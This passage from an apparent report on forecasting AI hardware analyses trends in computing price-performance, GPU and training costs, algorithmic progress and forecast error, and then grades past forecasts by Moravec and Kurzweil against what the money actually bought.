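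He also mixed the two scales once, when he reported that the fastest supercomputer's speed grew by 87 percent a year from 1993 to 2006 and called this faster than the growth for smaller computers. The 87 percent is ordinary annual growth. On the logarithmic scale it is 63 percent, almost the same as the 64 percent he found for the speed of smaller computers between 1982 and 2001. Supercomputers were also poor value, so a large budget did not necessarily buy computing as cheaply as a small one. A supercomputer that IBM sold for $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell.

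Official statistics show a much slower fall in prices. From 1969 to 2004, the United States government's index for computers and their accessories fell by 18.7 percent a year on the logarithmic scale, compared with 50.7 percent in Nordhaus's series for almost the same years. Part of the gap arises because computers also include disc drives, software and cases, which do not get cheaper as quickly as arithmetic does. In late 2005, Nordhaus found that the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218. The official index is unsuitable for forecasting computing power because it measures the prices of what households and firms buy.

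An earlier version of the series, from 2001, still circulates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the vertical axis of the 2001 version's main chart seems to be mislabelled, by about seven orders of magnitude compared with other sources. The slope of the line is usable, but prices read off the chart will be badly wrong.

### Price-performance since 2006

Nordhaus's record ends just when clock rates stalled. Coyle and Hampton (*Twenty-first century progress in computing*, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after that when they included new types of chip and cloud computing. They date the slowdown in this decline to the mid-2010s.

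Most AI work now runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips. Epoch AI combined two datasets to get prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. In a later analysis, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the amount buyers spent on them.

| What the estimate covers | Doubling time in years (range) | Annual growth | Gain in ten years |
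|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 33% | 17-fold |
| The best-value GPUs of each month | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 26% | 10-fold |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 40% | 28-fold |
| 91 GPUs, at 16 bits | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 35% | 20-fold |
| The average dollar spent on AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.3) | 49% | 54-fold |

The ranges for the GPUs are 95 percent confidence intervals, and the range for the average dollar is a 90 percent interval. Over ten years, a doubling time of 1.7 years gives three times the gain of a doubling time of 2.46 years, so it matters whether the two figures really conflict.

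These estimates measure different things. In the study of 470 GPUs, a model that sold a few thousand units counts as much as one that sold millions. The computing power that the average dollar buys depends on which chips people choose, so it jumps when buyers move to a new generation. It grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The trend for machine-learning GPUs may include a similar effect. Laboratories had more money each year and moved from mid-range GPUs to the best available, which makes their hardware appear to improve faster than hardware in general. For this reason, Epoch AI preferred a doubling time of 2.5 years as its estimate of the underlying trend up to 2021.

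The 49 percent figure also depends on fitting a line through an uneven series. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, computing per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40 percent a year, doubling every 2.1 years. The statistical ranges also overlap slightly, so the evidence that progress has sped up since 2021 is weak.

### Number formats and one-off gains

The older analysis counts plain 32-bit operations, while the newer one multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number, so that using shorter numbers doesn't in itself raise the chip's score. An H100 scores about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but only 2.1 × 10^15 with plain 32-bit arithmetic. Its matrix units account for this difference of about a factor of seven.

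A gain of that kind happens only once. NVIDIA's GB300, from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100, from 2016, on this measure and costs 5.5 times as much, so its performance per dollar is 37 times as high. That is an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years, the same rate as the recent trend. But the P100 had no matrix units. If these account for a sevenfold gain, as on the H100, all other changes improved performance per dollar only about fivefold, or 20 percent a year.

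Changing number formats partway along a trend line causes a similar error. Support for lower-precision numbers raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). If a chart started with 32-bit speeds and ended ten years later with 16-bit speeds, and the switch brought the full tenfold gain, a true growth rate of 33 percent a year would appear as 67 percent. Extending that line assumes another tenfold gain from formats in the following decade, when there are few bits left to remove.

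A doubling time between 2 and 2.5 years seems the most defensible for forecasting general hardware over the next few years. The 1.7-year figure fairly describes how quickly the computing power AI companies get for their money has doubled recently.

### List prices, paid prices and rent

Many AI chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid from reported deals, company statements and the value of orders. For the H100, it used $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. For the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, it used what they paid their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300. Part of that advantage is NVIDIA's profit margin, which Google does not pay, and an outside customer could not have bought the TPU at Google's price.

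At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. At 16 bits that is about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s cost roughly $11,000. This price excludes the servers, networks and buildings the chips need.

A buyer who needs a total number of FLOP, for example to train a model, cares more about the cost of an hour's use. Nordhaus's method gives it:

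cost per hour = price × (interest + depreciation) ÷ hours used per year + running costs

With his assumptions, a $26,000 H100 costs $2.60 an hour before electricity. Data centres run day and night, and using the chip for all 8,760 hours in a year lowers the cost to 59 cents an hour. But his 10 percent depreciation is too low for AI chips, because rapid progress makes them lose value faster. If new chips offer 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, an old chip has to lose a third of its value each year to compete, which raises the cost to about $1.28 an hour.

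The H100's actual price fell by only about 7 percent a year because demand was strong. Rental prices also respond to demand, and they cover the cloud company's power, buildings and profit. They can therefore stay flat or rise while new chips improve quickly. Rental prices show what customers pay, but over a short period they are a poor measure of how fast the technology is improving.

### The 2026 memory shortage

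Components can also become more expensive. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce, which raised the prices of phones and computers.

The effect of a rise in memory prices on a forecast depends on how much of the machine's cost is memory. If memory makes up a third of the cost and its price doubles, the machine costs a third more and offers 25 percent less computing per dollar. At 49 percent growth a year, that cancels about nine months of progress. Memory might make up most of the cost of a machine for a brain model, in which case the same price rise would nearly double the machine's cost and cancel well over a year and a half of progress.

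Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025, so it doesn't cover the shortage. Shortages usually end when manufacturers build more factories, so this one is probably little help in predicting the price of memory in 2040, but it makes the cost of a machine in 2027 much harder to predict.

### How much AI computing there is

Price-performance is the computing that one dollar buys. The amount of computing in the world also depends on how many dollars people spend, and in recent years it has grown much faster than price-performance. Multiplying spending by computing per dollar in Epoch AI's quarterly figures gives the amounts sold:

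| Year | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Computing per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Computing sold (equivalent H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | 0.88 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 1.09 | 5.0 million |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 2.08 | 15.7 million |

In 2024, most of the growth came from spending, which tripled while computing per dollar rose 23 percent. In 2025, spending rose 63 percent and computing per dollar rose 91 percent. A forecaster who saw only the last column might attribute the growth in both years to better hardware.

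Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, companies bought chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach nearly 60 million H100s by the end of 2026, with a combined peak of about 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. This figure is rough because it leaves out chips from before 2023 and some smaller makers, and includes chips that have broken down or don't yet have a building and power.

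Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the current rates for several related quantities:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |
| AI computing sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

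Sales of AI computing grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have since grown 2.5-fold a year. The total stock of AI computing has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.6-fold a year, because a stock eventually grows as fast as sales when sales grow steadily and few chips retire.

These figures measure only arithmetic. Epoch AI also tracks how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, using an index that includes memory and the links between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year, so recent chips have evidently improved in more than arithmetic. Brain models may benefit less from this than language models, because a chip can read a language model's parameters in long, orderly blocks.

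### Training compute

The compute used in frontier training runs, the largest of their time, has grown faster than computing prices have fallen or sales have risen. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models of all sizes had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, compared with 5.3-fold for models among the ten largest at their release. Growth at the frontier seems to have slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, so developers could scale them up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

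The slowdown depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI left out two versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because they used most of their compute for simulated games. Including both lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

Projecting fourfold annual growth forward from GPT-3, which was released in May 2020 and took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, matches later models well. It gives 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, released in those months, took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 would have been less sure of the growth rate, because the data up to then supported anything from about threefold to sevenfold a year. That range gives 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for December 2023.

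There are two useful ways to split up the growth:

training compute = money spent × computing per dollar

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak reached × length of the run

In the first, compute grew fivefold and cost grew 3.5-fold, so computing per dollar grew 1.43-fold, close to the 1.49-fold growth in the chip data. Spending therefore accounts for most of the increase in compute, 78 percent on a logarithmic scale.

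The second split is between the speed of the chips and how developers use them. If each chip's speed doubles every 2.3 years, as Rahman found for AI hardware, faster chips contribute 1.35-fold growth a year. The remaining 3.7-fold growth has to come from using more chips, running them for longer and keeping them busier. Epoch AI's dashboard lists more chips and longer runs as sources of the growth, but not how much each contributes.

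Longer runs can help only for a while. Going from one month to three triples the compute, which at fivefold growth a year is worth about eight months of the trend. Beyond some length a run wastes effort, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and cannot change the chips or the method once the run has begun. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, the result is proportional to

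L × e^(−g × L)

where L is the length of the run in years. This is greatest when L = 1/g. With hardware improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is about 1.5, so the best length is around eight months. Developers can update some methods during a run, which would make longer runs worthwhile, but not many times longer.

Spending has more room to grow, but it can't keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. If its spending grew fourfold a year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in 2029 and $10 trillion in 2030, which is about a third of current US annual output. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, so it would run into the same problem a year or two later.

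The supply of chips also limits how large training runs can grow. If training runs grow fivefold a year while the world's AI computing grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that computing doubles each year. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 2.5 percent of the estimated world total. If the largest run used all of that capacity today, then at these rates the largest run in a little over five years would need every AI chip in the world.

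Construction plans point to an earlier slowdown. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, according to the dashboard. That is 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 about 14 months later, a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year. Since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, few sites of that size beyond those already known can open before late 2028. Training compute could still grow faster than the largest site if developers train one model across several sites or use a larger share of each site for training. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030. After that, improvement in hardware price-performance is the trend most likely to continue, but by itself it would raise training compute by only 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year.

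### Algorithmic progress

Developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The term covers better training data, new model designs and distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the improvement was fourfold a year. The third estimate, threefold a year, comes from a study of the cost of running trained models.

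In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged for them. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. On tests of science and mathematics, it fell five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best value. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at models that anyone may download and run, where competing hosts keep profit margins thin, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall in cost was about threefold a year.

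The agreement between the three numbers is less impressive than it looks. The remainder includes whatever the two corrections missed, so it does not directly measure algorithmic progress. It also concerns running a model, while the 8-month halving time concerns training. A small distilled model may be very cheap to run, even though the large model it learned from had to be trained first.

Other estimates are much further apart. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. He modelled whether AI research could speed itself up without more chips, and it did in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined. Self-sustaining acceleration never happened with the slowest fifth of the rates he tried, and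 it happened 85 percent of the time with the fastest fifth.

Some forecasters multiply the growth in training compute by algorithmic progress to estimate the growth in "effective compute". Fivefold growth in training compute and 2.8-fold algorithmic progress give 14-fold growth a year. This estimate is uncertain because both numbers are, and it is useful only for goals that better algorithms can help reach.

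### The falling cost of a given result

The fastest trend is the fall in what users pay for a given result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, about 8 percent of the original cost (0.53^4) is left after four quarters, a 13-fold fall in a year.

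Their best-known example is a score of 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, reaching that score with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725 times less. Hardware improving at 49 percent a year would have made the same computation only 1.8 times cheaper over 18 months, so the remaining 400-fold drop has to come from something other than hardware improvement.

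Some of the fall in cost comes from smaller models and shorter answers, and some from pricing. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Companies may also sell at a loss to win customers, which lowers the price without improving efficiency.

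Estimates also depend on whether researchers count the price per token or the cost of a whole answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared prices per token and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Both later studies count the cost of a whole answer. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so a cheaper token does not guarantee a cheaper answer. Gundlach and colleagues think this is one reason their estimate is lower.

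Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* (2026) points out that in the comparison with other technologies, the figures for computing end in 2001. Roodman and Bye say the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as that of computing, which seems to be a ratio of logarithmic rates. That ratio implies that computing per dollar grew by about 53 percent a year. The rate for AI chips since 2023 is similar, at 49 percent a year, so the early cutoff matters little.

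Reaching the best available score has become more expensive, even as the cost of reaching any given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall.

Forecasters cannot use the 13-fold annual fall in the price of exam answers to predict when a brain emulation will be affordable, because an emulation cannot switch to an easier method. Better software could run its neuron model more efficiently, but we cannot infer by how much from the price of exam answers. If a project costs a thousand times too much today, a 13-fold annual fall in price would make it affordable in 2.7 years. If computing power per dollar instead grew by 49 percent a year, it would take 17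 years.

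## Turning a requirement and a trend into a date

With an estimate of the computing required, a budget and a rate of improvement, a forecaster can calculate a date in one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(computing required ÷ computing the budget buys now)

The logarithm gives the number of times computing per dollar has to double. For example, if the budget buys an eighth of the required computing power, computing per dollar has to double three times.

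### A worked example

Forecasters have often asked when a $1,000 machine will match a brain. In 2025 an H100 cost about $26,000 and had a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For AI chips since 2023, the table uses both the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI fitted to the whole series and the 2.1-year doubling time calculated from only the first and last quarters.

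| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Doublings needed from 2025 | Date if doubling takes 1.7 years | Date if doubling takes 2.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | −1.9 | 2022 | 2021 |
| 10^15 | 4.7 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 10^17 | 11.3 | 2044 | 2049 |
| 10^21 | 24.6 | 2067 | 2077 |

A negative number of doublings puts the date in the past, so at the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range the $1,000 machine already exists.

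The date depends far more on the requirement than on the trend. Each factor of ten in the requirement adds 3.3 doublings, or about six to seven years. Carlsmith's range covers four factors of ten, which spreads the date over 23 to 28 years, depending on the doubling time. Switching between doubling times of 1.7 and 2.1 years moves the date for 10^15 by only two years. Any doubling time within the 90 percent interval around the 1.7-year figure, from 1.4 to 2.3 years, puts that date between 2032 and 2036. Neuroscience research would therefore improve the forecast more than research on chip prices. The trend matters more for distant targets, and at 10^21 the choice between 1.7 and 2.1 years moves the date by ten years.

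The dates also depend a little on the starting point. The H100 was three years old in 2025, and starting instead from what the average dollar bought at the end of that year makes the dates about a year earlier. But a $1,000 machine also needs a case, memory and a power supply. If only a quarter of the money goes on the processor, as in the Dell that Nordhaus priced in 2005, the dates are about four years later.

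### Choosing the budget

The $1,000 budget gives the date when a household could buy the machine. Businesses would use such machines long before that, because an employer compares the cost of an hour of computing with the cost of an hour of human work. In June 2026, private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked, including benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

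The hourly cost of an H100 follows from Nordhaus's formula, with inputs from a model of a large American data centre by Epoch AI. Interest and depreciation come to 24 percent of the purchase price each year. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the computers' own consumption. If the chip is busy 71 percent of the time, the model's utilisation rate, then each hour of use costs:

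Chip: $26,000 × 0.24 ÷ (8,760 hours × 0.71) = $1.00

Electricity: 0.7 kilowatts × 1.14 × $0.0834 = $0.07

An H100 costs $1.07 an hour, so the average hourly wage pays for 44 of them, with a combined peak of 4.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. On this budget, 10^15 FLOP/s is already cheap, and 10^17 FLOP/s becomes affordable in about 2027, roughly twenty years before $1,000 will buy it.

The chip's lifetime affects the result more than electricity does. At 10 percent interest, recovering 24 percent a year corresponds to a life of a little under six years. A three-year life raises the cost to $1.75 an hour, and a seven-year life lowers it to $0.93. The dates for these two costs are less than two years apart.

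These costs leave out servers, networks and buildings, which rental prices include. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the wage rents only 17 chips, which pushes the date for 10^17 FLOP/s back to 2031 or 2032.

GPU rents are a poor guide to the trend because they also depend on demand, and in 2026 they rose. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's finding that H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January and that even six-year-old A100s had become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise and attributes it to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to demand from newly funded laboratories.

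The earliest date at which anyone could run the machine depends on the largest cluster. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, with a peak of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. On paper, it already exceeds the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought very likely to be enough. It draws about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a site of that size costs about $42 billion.

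### Error bars on the trend

Epoch AI's interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years reflects how well a straight line fits twelve quarters of data and does not allow for the trend changing later. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built a model that allows for accumulating surprises and tested it on past technologies.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

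this year's log cost = last year's log cost + average yearly change + random shock

A forecaster who fits a line expects costs to return to it after a bad year, whereas in a random walk the setback is permanent and progress continues from the higher cost. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out, so an unusual starting year can distort the forecast.

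If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (h + h²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term covers shocks that have yet to happen. The second covers the error in the estimated average, which the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead, five years of data give 10 + 20 = 30, and twenty years of data give 10 + 5 = 15. Even an endless record would leave the 10.

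Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They then made 6,391 forecasts from successive past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous six years of costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

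The reason seems to be that good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock carry over into the next, with a strength θ, which changes the variance to

K² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)

With θ set to 0.63, the model matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. Using longer records, up to 16 years, also reduced the errors by about as much as the model predicts. This is evidence against using only the latest few years, even if they seem more relevant.

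The test somewhat favoured the method, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, because its cost had risen. At the longest horizons, technologies also tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though there is little data for those horizons.

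### An interval for ten years ahead

Applying the model to computing requires a value for K, and Farmer and Lafond did not estimate one for AI chips. Their figures for the closest technologies are 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory. Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every two years, that the record runs from 2006 to 2025 (19 yearly changes), and that K is 0.24. Ten years ahead, the bracket divided by 1 + θ² comes to 27.4, so

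standard deviation = 0.24 × √27.4 = 1.26

The central forecast is a 32-fold gain in computing per dollar from 2025 to 2035. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.26), or about 8. The interval therefore runs from 4-fold to 250-fold. With the noisier DRAM figure, it runs from almost no progress to about 850-fold. Extending Epoch AI's range of growth rates for ten years gives only 22-fold to 160-fold, which is far too narrow for a forecast based on three years of data.

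The same calculation can give the probability that $1,000 will buy a certain speed by a certain year:

| Year | Chance of 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000 | Chance of 10^17 FLOP/s for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | Under 1% |
| 2035 | 57% | Under 1% |
| 2040 | 88% | 6% |
| 2045 | 96% | 33% |

A table like this is more useful than a single date, but its probabilities cover only the price of chips at peak speed. A full forecast would also average over the possible requirements, weighting 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

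Even these error bars can be too narrow. Nordhaus found a 1,700-fold gain between 1985 and 1995, but a forecaster in 1985 with forty years of data would have predicted a 38-fold gain. Even with the DRAM figure for K, the top of the forecast's 90 percent interval would have been about 740-fold. Farmer and Lafond also note that progress in computers has accelerated over long periods, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about 50 years or less.

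### Time or production

Extending a trend by the calendar assumes that progress depends on time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed instead that an aircraft's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with five alternatives on 62 technologies, again by making forecasts from past dates. One of the alternatives was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

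Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The gap between them widened at long horizons but was only borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws. Adding variables can make forecasts worse when the record is short. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

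The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a logarithmic rate g and cost falls at a logarithmic rate r, then

cost ∝ production^(−r/g)

which is Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, conclude that Moore's law is just as good for forecasting a future in which business continues as usual, and more convenient, because it needs no forecast of production. Wright's law is more useful when production is likely to change course, provided that production really causes the fall in cost.

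AI chips may be such a case. Computing per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 2.6-fold a year. Using the stock as a rough measure of cumulative production, the exponent in Wright's law is ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.6, or 0.42, so each doubling of production cuts the cost of computing by a quarter. If the construction boom faded and the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, computing per dollar would grow 18 percent a year under Wright's law. It would double every 4.1 years instead of every 1.7, and a $1,000 machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would arrive in about 2044 instead of 2033.

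That is probably too pessimistic. Cheaper chips also encourage people to buy more of them, so some of the relationship comes from prices affecting demand. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Christopher Magee and others on technologies that kept improving exponentially even when experience did not grow exponentially. But *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) cites a study of the Second World War, when governments suddenly ordered far more of many products. That study found that higher demand did lower prices, and that a simple exponential trend predicted about as well as Wright's law. For chips, it is sensible to calculate both dates and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty.

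### Common errors

Forecasters often use peak speed as if programs could sustain it. CerebroSim, the largest brain-sized simulation, ran at 1.1 percent of peak. At that efficiency, sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s requires a peak of 9 × 10^16, which adds 6.5 doublings, or 11 to 14 years, to the forecast. A $1,000 machine that can sustain this speed then arrives in the mid to late 2040s. The 91 H100s needed to sustain it cost about $97 an hour, roughly twice what an employer pays a person.

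An emulation can need a larger machine for its memory than for its speed. Storing 10^15 synapses takes the memory of about 100,000 H100s, which would cost over $100,000 an hour. The date formula still works, but the forecaster has to use memory per dollar instead of FLOP/s per dollar.

Another error is to extend a spending trend without end. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When a budget grows as well, the rates add:

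1 ÷ combined doubling time = 1 ÷ doubling time of computing per dollar + 1 ÷ doubling time of the budget

If the largest site's computing power doubles every seven months and computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, spending on the site must double about every eleven months. Better chips account for only a third of the growth in computing power. If spending keeps doubling at this pace from $42 billion in late 2026, the largest site would cost $10 trillion by about the end of 2033.

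The choice of trend can move the date by years. Suppose a project needs a sustained 10^21 FLOP/s and its program runs at 1.1 percent of the hardware's peak speed, so that it needs a site about 60 times as large as Colossus 2. The seven-month trend gives a date of 2030, while better chips alone, on a fixed budget, give 2037 to 2039. The later dates deserve more weight because the money is already running short. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders will eventually want to see revenue. A careful forecast would therefore assume that the budget grows quickly for a few years and then no faster than the economy.

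Forecasters also confuse running a system with training it. A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s may be fast enough to run a program with human abilities, but it would take over 600 years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that went into training GPT-4. Doing this training in 100 days would take a cluster that sustains 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to run 2,300 such programs at once. If developers get human-level software by training it, running one copy will therefore be cheap by the time the software exists. Its arrival date depends mainly on when developers can train it, and depends little on when a $1,000 machine could run it.

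### Whether enough hardware brings the software

A forecaster who treats a date for hardware as a date for human-level machines has to assume that the software will be ready at about the same time.

The argument for this assumption is based on training. Programmers once had to work out by hand how a machine should recognise a face or translate a sentence. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computing, data and other resources into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Cheap computing also lets researchers test more ideas, including ones for better training methods. On this view, the software is delayed mainly by a lack of computing to train it, so a forecast that includes training compute already accounts for much of the difficulty of writing the software.

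The K computer shows both the strength and the weakness of this argument. In 2013 it had a peak speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. It could have done the arithmetic for hundreds of copies of a language model like DeepSeek-V3.2, but nobody had such a program. A forecaster who expected human-level software soon after the hardware to run it would have been badly wrong. But training GPT-4 on K would have taken 56 years at peak speed, so part of what was missing in 2013 was computing power.

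The rest was knowledge, which is the best argument against the assumption. Better methods and data have reduced the training compute needed for a given result by about 2.8-fold a year, or 30,000-fold over ten years, which is comparable to the growth in hardware. Carlsmith points to a framework from AI Impacts in which many combinations of hardware and software give the same performance, so no single amount of hardware marks the point at which a machine matches a person. Good ideas can bring the date forward, and a missing idea can delay it by a number of years that no one can predict from a price trend.

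The assumption seems reasonable for matching task performance if "enough hardware" means enough to train systems and run many experiments, and if the forecaster adds a wide margin for missing ideas. It fails for emulation because the software has to contain brain measurements that researchers do not yet have.

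## How early forecasts from computing power fared

Several forecasts based on computing power are now old enough to check, including Moravec's first, from the 1970s, and a dated list that Kurzweil published in 1999. A forecast's date can be right because two errors cancelled, or wrong because of one bad number in otherwise sound reasoning, so checking only the date, as people usually do, is not enough to judge the reasoning.

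### Grading a forecast in parts

A fair grader marks four parts separately:

- the requirement, or how much computing the forecaster thought a brain was worth
- the hardware trend, or how fast computing per dollar would improve
- the date when a stated sum would buy the required computing
- the claim about capability, or what machines would do once they had that much computing

Suppose a forecaster overestimates both the computing power required and the progress in hardware by a factor of ten. On the forecast date, machines will have exactly the computing power required, so the forecast will look accurate despite both errors.

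Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to simulate human behaviour, so we can only check whether an early estimate falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and how it compares with working AI systems. Hardware forecasts are much easier to check, provided we use the budget and date given in the original text. Forecasts for 2029 or 2050 are still open, even if they look accurate now.

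The table compares the main hardware forecasts with what the money actually bought, counting one instruction or calculation as one FLOP.

| Forecast | Computing required (per second) | Budget | Forecast date | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 10^12 | $1 million | 1988 | About 10^9 in 1990 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | Before 2010 | Over 10^13 in 2004, for $6 million |
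| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | 2030 | 3.8 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 3.8 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | About $6,000 in 2019 prices | 2019 | About 10^13, for over $10,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2023 | 1.4 to 5 × 10^14, by his own figures |

The 2025 figures are for a share of an H100, at its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

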